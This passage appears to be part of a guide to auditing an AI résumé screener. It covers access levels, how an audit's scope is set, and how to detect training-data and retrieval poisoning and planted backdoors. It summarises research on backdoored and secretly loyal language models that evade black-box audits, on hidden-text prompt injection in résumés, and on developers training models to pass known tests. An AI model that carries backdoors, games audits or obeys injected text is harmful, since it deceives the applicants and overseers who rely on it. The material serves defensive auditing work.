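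Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 44 requirements that can serve as a checklist for this kind of scoping. They derived the first 43 from the 74 studies they reviewed, then invited 1,720 people to rate these and received 128 valid responses. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. Two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover outside suppliers, so the researchers added the 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

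An audit should state its claim, the system's boundary, the conditions it tests, and what it excludes and why. It should also identify who selected and paid the auditor. An access policy should list what the auditor can and cannot inspect.

The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience assessing or auditing robustness. They rated whether each requirement was desirable, and few people object to good documentation or clear responsibilities. Nobody has tested whether audits that follow the list find more faults, or whether two auditors who use it reach the same verdict. Deloitte helped fund the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

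The list also fits bias less well than the other exposures. The researchers excluded papers that dealt only with fairness, and they define robustness as maintaining acceptable behaviour when inputs or conditions change. Unless someone specifies that acceptable behaviour includes equal treatment, a screener that consistently marks women down could count as robust. The auditor therefore has to add the bias claim.

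### What each level of access allows

With **black-box access**, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. **White-box access** adds the model's weights and internal states, and the ability to fine-tune it. **Grey-box access** refers to the many partial arrangements between these two. For example, an auditor might see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs but not its weights. **Outside-the-box access** covers material about how the company built and uses the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

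The table is adapted from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The last column shows what an auditor could do with outside-the-box material alone.

| Method | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box material alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks developed on another model | Yes | Yes | No |
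| Attacks guided by gradients, which show how changes to an input affect the output | No | Yes | No |
| Study of the model's internal states | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning to bring out dormant behaviour | No | Yes | No |
| Checks of the training data | No | No | Yes |
| Review of code, methods and earlier test results | No | No | Yes |

The screener is unusual because its base model is open-weight. An auditor can download and fully examine the base model without the company's permission, but not the fine-tuned version. Applicants can download the base model too. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open model and then transferred them. The threat model for hidden text therefore assumes that the applicant has a copy of the base model.

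### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Those guesses tend to miss backdoors and unusual attacks, such as text that looks like nonsense to a person. No finite set of tests can prove that the model has no faults. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

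White-box methods can search for harmful inputs more efficiently and sometimes give evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to a user's politics. If a classifier could not predict from the model's internal states whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than fair-looking answers. An auditor could test in the same way whether the screener's internal states reveal an applicant's sex, although these techniques are still imperfect. Outside-the-box access lets the auditor trace a problem to particular data or decisions.

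Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested part of this argument. They trained three sizes of an open-weight model, Qwen-2.5, to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations where the user already held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and almost never in others. The researchers then questioned the models with five black-box techniques, collecting 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of auditor knowledge.

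An auditor who did not know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even when told the condition that activated the behaviour. Knowing the politician's name raised the best detection rate to only 17%. Without the name, an automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones. However, another language model that rated samples of the training conversations for signs of concern identified poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations.

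This is good evidence that black-box questioning can miss planted behaviour. It supports giving auditors access to data more than access to weights, because the comparison did not include white-box methods. The poisoned examples were also conspicuous because they encouraged extreme acts. A corrupt recruiter's approval of a mediocre candidate would look like any other approval, so reading the screener's records one at a time might not work nearly as well.

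*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives direct evidence of how the actual system behaves, works on any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, because black-box access can be the minimum without being enough to test every claim. Diakopoulos proposes matching access to the audit's scope and the behaviour in question. For the screener, an auditor can calculate impact ratios from outputs and applicants' groups without seeing the weights. Testing the poisoning claim requires the training records, and an auditor who cannot get them should not give a verdict on it.

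Deeper audits also cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that auditing a frontier AI company for a few weeks to a few months, mainly through black-box access, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit with deeper access and several months of work might cost $1 million or more. Auditing a single résumé screener should cost far less, but the trade-off between price and depth is similar. At the cheaper level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and cannot expect to detect deliberate concealment.

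### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets, and that stolen weights could help people misuse a powerful model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do most white-box tests without being able to copy the weights. The company can keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's code there. It can also give the auditor a mock model and dataset for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. For unrestricted access, auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and penalties, which financial auditors already accept, add legal protection.

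These replies are convincing in principle, but parts of the technology are unfinished. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some internal information could let someone reconstruct a model's weights, and that designing an interface that is both secure and flexible is still an open problem. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the software group OpenMined that protected both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but the trial used only small systems that were not in production. Brundage and colleagues also want a secure environment to stop the company from watching or influencing the tests, since it could otherwise prepare for the next audit.

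For the screener, keeping the weights secret matters less than protecting the applicants' personal data, because most of the weights started out public. Where the law keeps these data from the auditor and the company's staff have to run the tests, the auditor can first check the code on invented records. The auditor then needs a way to confirm that the staff ran the agreed code on all the real records. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do.

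### The model or the whole system, from inside or outside

Testing the model alone is cheaper and makes faults easier to locate, but applicants deal with the whole system, and testing that can give the opposite result. *ResumeShield* describes a defence with three stages of filtering and a fourth that puts the candidate's text in a separate channel, which the operator instructs the model to treat only as material to judge. The detector caught 94.4% of the hidden text with no false alarms on clean résumés, but with the filters alone, 16.7% of attacks still changed the screening outcome. The separate channel alone stopped every attack in the test.

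An auditor who looked only at the detector would have overestimated the filters, while attacking the model without the separate channel would have made the complete system look weaker than it was. It makes sense to base the verdict on the whole system and use component tests to explain any failures. An auditor with black-box access often can't run those component tests because, as Casper and colleagues point out, they can't separate a filter from the model behind it.

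The choice of auditor also affects access. Vadlamani and colleagues note that internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside firms have partial access, and independent researchers and users see only outputs. Internal auditors know the system's history and can get records quickly, but they may depend on the managers whose work they check. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audits alone independent enough to give credible assurance.

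A combined arrangement would suit the screener: internal engineers could assemble the records and run tests on personal data, while an outside auditor writes the claims, chooses the samples and reaches the verdict. The auditor should also get the training logs directly from the engineers who keep them, not through the recruitment department, because the attacker could be a recruiter whose manager may not want to find him. If the claim depends on how the developer trained the base model, the auditor will also need access to the developer's records, which a small customer is unlikely to get.

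### How a narrow scope produces an empty pass

Suppose an auditor types 299 attacks directly into the December model, finds that none of them gets a recommendation, and reports that the screener passed. The test was honest and the arithmetic is correct, but Brundage and colleagues describe four ways a true finding about one part of an organisation can mislead people about the whole, and all four could apply here.

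The company may use more than one version of the model. If 6,000 of the year's applications go through an unlisted model for accounting posts, the audit won't show how that model treats them. The set-up may also have changed since the test. For example, an engineer might have relaxed the hidden-text filter in January because it was rejecting too many genuine résumés, while leaving the model unchanged.

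Components that are safe separately can still fail when combined. The auditor typed the attacks in, which bypassed the software that extracts text from PDFs. A real résumé might split an instruction between the visible page and the file's hidden description, and the extraction software could join the pieces before passing them to the model.

Finally, the company may control applicants' access more tightly than its staff's. Applicants can't reach the scores, but every recruiter might be able to edit past decisions in the training database. Someone with that access could favour an agency's candidates without using hidden text. An accurate report would state that 299 attacks typed into the December warehouse model failed, and that the auditor did not test PDF files, the accounting version or access to the training data.

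## Checking training data and data feeds for poisoning

An auditor who can see the training records can check who could have corrupted them, search them for signs that someone did, and measure how many corrupted records it would take to change the model. The search alone is not enough, because available screening methods miss many attacks on language-model data.

### Where the records came from

A dataset's provenance is the documented history of where each record came from and who has changed it. The auditor traces each part of the training file to its source. In the screener's case, the text comes from applicants through the extraction software, and the decisions come from the recruitment software. The number of records should also match. If recruiters decided on 10,000 applications and the training file has 10,180 records, someone needs to explain the extra 180.

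A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and even a one-character edit produces a different string. If the company stores a hash of every record at each retraining, the auditor can recalculate the hashes later and see which records have changed. A single hash for the whole file would reveal only that something had changed. Matching hashes don't show that a record was accurate when it was hashed, and they don't rule out an edit by someone who could also replace the stored hash. The company should therefore keep the hashes where neither recruiters nor data engineers can change them.

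The auditor then takes the list of accounts that can change the records, drawn up during scoping, and compares it with the log of what each account did. Shared accounts are a problem because a log entry under "recruitment team" doesn't show which person acted. The auditor also compares the current data with the copy from the last audit. People rarely have a good reason to change old decisions, so if 60 of the September quarter's rejections have since become approvals, the auditor looks up who made each edit and when.

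The auditor also needs to check the downloaded base model's hash against the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file in transit, but the auditor still has to test the finished model for any backdoor that was in the file when the developer published it.

### How many records one recruiter could supply

Attackers can still poison user feedback after a model is released. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who could only type prompts and vote on a model's answers. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary feedback samples and 100 malicious ones, it chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% without any malicious feedback. Its general test scores barely changed.

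The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. In a preliminary experiment, only 16% of its answers contained the planted content, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 samples were malicious. The screener's decision to recommend or not is closer to multiple choice, so the 73% figure is probably more relevant, though a model that scores résumés may respond differently.

If the company has forty recruiters, each supplies an average of 250 of a quarter's 10,000 feedback records. The threat model allows for a busy recruiter who decides on 400, or 4% of the total. To plant a backdoor, however, he needs to approve résumés that contain the trigger, and the number of those depends on what his account can do. Suppose the staffing agency submits 50 résumés that mention its invented certificate.

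| What the recruiter's account can do | Approved résumés with the trigger it could supply in a quarter |
|---|---|
| Decide on applications that the software assigns at random | About 2 |
| Choose applications from the queue | Up to 50 |
| Also upload or edit résumés | Up to 400 |
| Also change colleagues' decisions | Up to 10,000 |

Assigning applications at random would cut his supply from 50 to about two with few drawbacks, although honest colleagues might approve some of the agency's other candidates on merit. The 400 is only an estimate of one person's workload. Unless the software enforces a cap, the auditor should look up the largest number of decisions any account has recorded in a quarter.

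### Retrieval sources

Some systems look up documents while they work, as the screener does with job descriptions. Anyone who alters those documents can change the output without waiting for the next retraining. Researchers call this poisoning too, although the model's weights stay the same.

Attackers seem to have little trouble getting a planted document retrieved. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that looks up construction regulations, with one planted passage per question. The system cited the planted passage in all 225 answers under attack, alongside the correct passages. Changing the answer is harder. In *TRIS* (2026), one planted document per question never succeeded, but two succeeded for 47% of questions and five for 66%. A filter kept the attack success rate at 10% or below.

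The screener reads only one job description per vacancy, so other documents are less likely to counteract a poisoned one. An auditor can compare each description with the version the hiring manager approved and check who edited it. Systems that retrieve many documents may need a tool to trace a wrong answer to its source. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui, 2026) describes one that hides pieces of the retrieved text and reruns the question to find the piece responsible. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) instead looks for a suspicious answer that recurs across retrieved documents. It performs worse when fewer documents are poisoned, so it would be a poor choice for finding one altered job description.

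### Screening the training records

**Label-consistency checks** look for decisions that do not fit the résumé. The auditor converts each résumé into a list of numbers that reflects its content, finds, say, the 20 most similar résumés for the same kind of job, and flags the record if most of those received the opposite decision. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a defence based on the same principle, which labels a new example by a vote among similar training examples.

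This check works if most of the similar records are honest and the poisoned decision is wrong on its merits. It could catch a corrupt approval of a weak candidate, but it would miss the agency's strong candidates because approving them was correct. An attacker could also defeat the check by sending 50 near-identical résumés, which would outnumber the honest ones around them.

The screener's records allow a more direct check because they identify the recruiter. For each recruiter and each phrase, the auditor can compare approval rates for résumés with and without the phrase. If a recruiter normally approves 10% of applicants, the chance that he approves all seven résumés containing an irrelevant phrase is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. Forty recruiters and 10,000 phrases give 400,000 comparisons, so to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor should flag only patterns with less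 than a one in eight million chance of arising by luck. For this recruiter, that takes at least seven approvals out of seven. A flagged phrase may still be innocent if it names a relevant qualification, such as a forklift licence, so the auditor should check whether the recruiter's colleagues also favour résumés that contain it.

**Outlier detection** compares how records appear inside a trained model. The best-known method, spectral signatures, starts by training a model on the suspect data and recording its internal representation of each example. For each label, the auditor subtracts the average representation and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the direction v in which the results vary most. Each example then gets a score:

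score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(x) is the example's representation and R̄ is the average for its label. The auditor removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. Activation clustering also uses what *BhashaGuard* (2026) describes as differences in neuron activations between poisoned and clean samples. It typically splits each label's examples into two groups, and the auditor inspects the smaller one.

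Both methods can work well if the poisoned records look different inside the model and are numerous enough to stand out. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports removing many, and often all, of the corrupted examples. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the method on poisoned images whose internal representations were close to those of clean images. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests, even when the researchers applied it to the correct category and let it flag more images than they had poisoned. With the screener, approved résumés also form natural groups, so the smaller cluster might contain accountants' résumés rather than poisoned ones.

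**Influence scores** estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular output. A simple version compares gradients, the directions in which training on an example pushes the model's parameters:

influence of record z on output x ≈ gradient(z) · gradient(x)

A large positive value means that training on z made the model more likely to produce x. The auditor could pick a weak résumé with a surprisingly high score and rank the quarter's records by their influence on that score. Auditors can also use influence values to trace bias. The auditor needs a suspicious output to start from, so the method does not help with a trigger that nobody has noticed. It also works poorly when thousands of records each contribute a little.

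Some gradient methods do not need a suspicious output. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data by each sample's gradients, but in its default tests 10% of the examples were poisoned. That would be 1,000 of the screener's records, more than twice as many as one busy recruiter decides on. A good result at that rate would not show that the filter can find 50 poisoned records.

### How screening performs on language-model data

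Recent results for detecting poisoned data are mostly poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples written to resemble ordinary contributions. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means catching every poisoned example with no false alarms.

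In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made the poison even harder to see. They instructed one model to answer ordinary questions briefly while secretly favouring a target, such as the United Kingdom, and removed every answer that mentioned the target or visibly praised it. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. The table gives the share of "name your favourite" questions that GPT-4.1 Mini answered with the target after each defence.

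| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Judge model that knew the attack and target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did no better than random removal. Paraphrasing helped considerably for three targets but not for the UK. The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, although it had flagged every example of an older, cruder attack.

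The test put the outlier methods at a disadvantage, however. By default, every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The researchers also took the representations from a separate text model instead of one trained on the suspect data. The results are strong evidence that reading examples one by one can fail, but they don't show how well spectral signatures would perform if 4% of the screener's records were poisoned.

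*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results for its filter, which caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average across 19 datasets and wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean ones. If it worked equally well on the screener's data, it would flag about 390 of a corrupt recruiter's 400 records, along with about 520 honest ones. But the researchers designed it for data that combine, for example, images and text, so an auditor can't assume it would work as well on résumés.

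Because results vary so much, the auditor needs to test the chosen check on the company's own data, using the 29 planted sets in the acceptance criterion. These should include small sets and strong candidates, because a check that finds only 400 bad approvals could miss the agency's 50 good ones.

### The 250-document study

Earlier research on poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more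 text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in all.

The researchers then compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

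In a smaller experiment that is closer to the screener's situation, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The study's main result concerns a very simple behaviour, and Anthropic, which took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also found that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant.

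Later work found backdoors that did. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of models' pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to run computer commands. When a request included a file path containing the trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. The backdoor did not show up in the model's ordinary test scores. In a single training run with a rarer trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%. This effect was much weaker than in the earlier study, even though that study used a tenth as many poisoned documents.

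The evidence on model size is mixed too. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted a preference through public discussion pages. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the largest. How much the absolute number of poisoned examples matters also depends on the attack. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000, so the share mattered more than the count.

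An auditor therefore shouldn't treat 250 as a safety limit. The screener's average recruiter happens to decide on 250 applications a quarter, but that doesn't mean he could plant a backdoor or that a colleague who decides on 200 could not. The company needs to measure how many poisoned examples a backdoor takes on its own system.

### Planting marked examples in a copy

To measure the screener's exposure, the auditor adds a known number of harmless marked records to a copy of the training data, retrains a copy of the model, and checks what changes. The marker could be an invented certificate that appears in no real résumé. The procedure for the corrupt-recruiter case is as follows:

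1. Choose rejected résumés at random, add the certificate and change the decisions to approvals.
2. Make versions of the data with 0, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 such records.
3. Retrain on each version with the company's normal procedure, at least three times, because results vary between runs.
4. Score 299 or more fresh test résumés with and without the certificate, and also with a similar-sounding one.
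5. Plot the share that the certificate lifts from rejection to recommendation against the number of marked records.

The similar-sounding certificate shows whether the model has learned to favour the marker itself or certificates in general. To imitate the agency, the auditor repeats the experiment with strong candidates whom recruiters really approved. The company must keep the altered data and models away from the live system and delete them afterwards.

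Retraining on the marked records alone, or on a small sample, takes less compute but can be misleading, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number sequences written by another model under instructions to answer in German. Each prompt contained the name Michael, and no sequence contained any German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean sequences with other names or none, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael.

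Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can't tell which of them predicts the behaviour. Clean examples of the same task show that it must be the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

L is the strength of the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500 (the researchers' illustrative values) and q = 1, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises L from about 3% to 76%. Unrelated clean data do not have this effect in the model, nor did general instructions in the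 German experiment. The auditor should therefore use the full set of real records.

Suppose the screener's plot stays flat up to 50 marked records, but at 400 a third of the test résumés are recommended because of the certificate. A recruiter who can only choose applications from the queue would then pose little danger by this route, but one who can upload résumés would be a serious risk. The company could remove the upload permission before spending money on a better filter. The flat part of the plot applies only to the kind of poison tested, and a more skilled attacker might need fewer records. The auditor should also retrain the altered model on another quarter of clean data, because Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened one of their backdoors only slowly.

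### Guaranteed limits from training in parts

A different approach gives a mathematical guarantee. In the method that Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced, the company divides its training records into k separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Adding or removing one record changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is certain to stay the same after

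(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down,

additions or removals, provided that ties go to the winning answer. (Otherwise, subtract one from the gap first.) Suppose 50 models vote on a résumé, 38 reject it and 12 approve it, and a tie counts as a rejection. The guarantee covers (38 − 12) / 2 = 13 records. Changing an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided the attacker has to poison training data for the trigger to work.

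This lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the drop on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

| Images | Models voting | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
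| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Guarantees against poisoning are weaker for harder tasks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned records a system can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples the best learner needs. A vote among k models can tolerate at most k/2 changes, so tolerating changes to all of a recruiter's 400 records would take at least 800 models. Each would be trained on about 12 résumés, too few to produce a useful model.

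It makes more sense to divide the data by recruiter. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts contributors into groups, trains a model for each group and takes a majority vote. The screener's 40 recruiters could form ten groups of four, with about 1,000 records each. If eight models reject a résumé and two approve it, three corrupt recruiters could not reverse the result, however many records each supplied. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses a related method that guarantees correct answers for 88% of MNIST test images when 20 of 1,000 contributors are malicious. Grouping needs some care when contributors' data differ, as they would if some recruiters hired only accountants. *CARVY-FL* (2026) found that choosing groups with these differences in mind gave better protection than random grouping.

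These guarantees apply only if the deployed system uses voting. An auditor can't calculate a guarantee for ten experimental models and apply it to the single model in use, so the company would have to run all ten on every résumé. Extending the method from fixed choices to written text is also recent and computationally demanding. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents the first framework for it, and finds that fine-tuning only part of the model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The company can avoid that difficulty by having each model vote only on whether to recommend the applicant.

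The guarantee from grouping records by recruiter also depends on the permissions that the auditor checked at the start. If one account can edit colleagues' decisions, a corrupt recruiter can affect every group. The agency can affect every group without such access, because its 50 résumés go to recruiters throughout the company. To limit the agency's influence, the company would have to group the records by résumé source.

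## Testing the deployed model for planted behaviour

Auditors often have to examine a model without its training data. A company that downloads an open-weight model rarely receives the text its developer used, and a corrupt employee may have deleted the records he altered. Asking the model questions is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger's black-box techniques found nothing in a model that favoured a particular politician unless the auditor already knew which politician it was. An auditor can instead look for unusual patterns in the weights, search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, get the model to reproduce parts of its training data, or compare it with its base model.

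### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for the traces that planting a backdoor leaves in a model's weights. Much of the evidence on this method comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* ("trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor). In each detection round, research teams received some clean and some backdoored models to learn from, then submitted detectors that NIST ran on models the teams had never seen.

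A typical detector works like this:

1. The auditor collects or trains many models of the same design, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. Software reduces each model to a list of summary numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer.
3. A standard classifier learns which combinations of numbers go with backdoors.
4. The auditor applies the classifier to the suspect model.

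The check is quick because it doesn't run the suspect model on any inputs. Having a clean source model also helps. Reese and colleagues report that detection became significantly easier when all the models in a set came from one source model, because a detector could subtract the source's weights and examine only the change.

The screener has such a starting point, but it is otherwise a poor candidate for weight analysis. The method performed best on small models, and in large ones the traces became statistically insignificant. A backdoor is also harder to detect in a network with far more capacity than its task needs, and the screener uses a whole language model to produce one score. The auditor would have to fine-tune many example models first, and the classifier might recognise only the kinds of backdoor the auditor had planted in them.

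TrojAI eventually ranked detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. An auditor judging a single model also needs a cut-off score, and can't tell from a high AUC how many backdoored models a particular cut-off misses.

### Trigger inversion

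Trigger inversion works backwards from a behaviour to the input that causes it. The auditor chooses an output and searches for a short piece of input, t, that produces this output whatever else the input contains. Over m ordinary inputs x₁ to xₘ, the search tries to maximise

(1/m) × Σ log P(chosen output | xᵢ with t added)

If a very small t is enough to produce one output but not the others, that t may be a trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's rounds, especially as the models grew, although it takes far more computation than weight analysis.

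The search is harder in language models because text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), which a program can't adjust gradually as it can the brightness of a pixel. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers and 33 trillion three-token ones. The final report concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

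Later tests partly support that conclusion. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the models answered harmful requests, labelled such requests as safe, became negative in tone or disparaged a particular person. The researchers assumed that the auditor had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data, clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger. The screener's auditor could be in a similar position, looking for undeserved recommendations.

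Three gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger. One of them starts with five tokens and keeps replacing them to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The searches found text that made models misbehave, but it was general-purpose attack text unrelated to the backdoor.

A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. The result shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger among thousands of candidates if it is on the list. That is feasible for a single-token trigger, because an auditor can try every token, but not for a trigger such as the name of an invented certificate,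 which has too many possibilities to try.

For the screener, the auditor can get around this problem if someone has already used the backdoor successfully, because the trigger must then appear in at least one recommended résumé. The auditor can list the phrases in the year's recommended résumés, insert each one into rejected résumés and count how many the screener now recommends. Testing 10,000 phrases on 150 résumés each would take 1.5 million scorings, about 37 times the screener's yearly workload. The auditor could cut this to 130,000 by first trying every phrase on ten résumés, then testing only the 200 that produced the most recommendations on 150 each. The list may need to be longer to include rare phrases, and it would still miss a trigger that nobody has used yet.

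### Triggers that nobody planted

If a phrase works like a trigger, the model may have learned that response by accident. TrojAI found that models often develop such weaknesses on their own by learning misleading shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans and warn that an attacker may be able to exploit them just like planted ones.

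The screener might have learned to associate a certain university's name with approval because recruiters have always liked its graduates. Adding the name to a weak résumé could then produce a recommendation. Without the decision records, the auditor can report the name and its effect but should say that the cause is undetermined.

In *ToxScreen*, some models were so easy to manipulate that the ranking became almost meaningless. In one model with a backdoor for mislabelling harmful requests, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. In another combination of model and attack, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is abnormal, so an auditor learns something even without finding the trigger.

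They also tried to separate planted triggers from other effective text by looking inside the model. For a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, they measured how strongly the refusal mechanism was active, B, and calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the model's weights and x for the input. M describes how a change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strength of that connection. For a candidate phrase c, the researchers then calculated

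ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the misleading ones and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The study uses a cut-off of 0.70 elsewhere, so an auditor can't simply copy either number. For the screener, the auditor would also have to replace refusal with an internal measure of "recommend this applicant".

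### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner gets its list of candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and it works in four steps:

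1. **Extract text.** It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied text.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. **Rank the candidates.** It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score, called a loss.
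4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate and flags the model if at least one candidate changes them enough.

The loss for a candidate x is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D]

A measures how much attention the model gives the candidate trigger while processing the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, or how unpredictable it is. D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. All three measures tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then produces the attacker's output instead of its usual answer.

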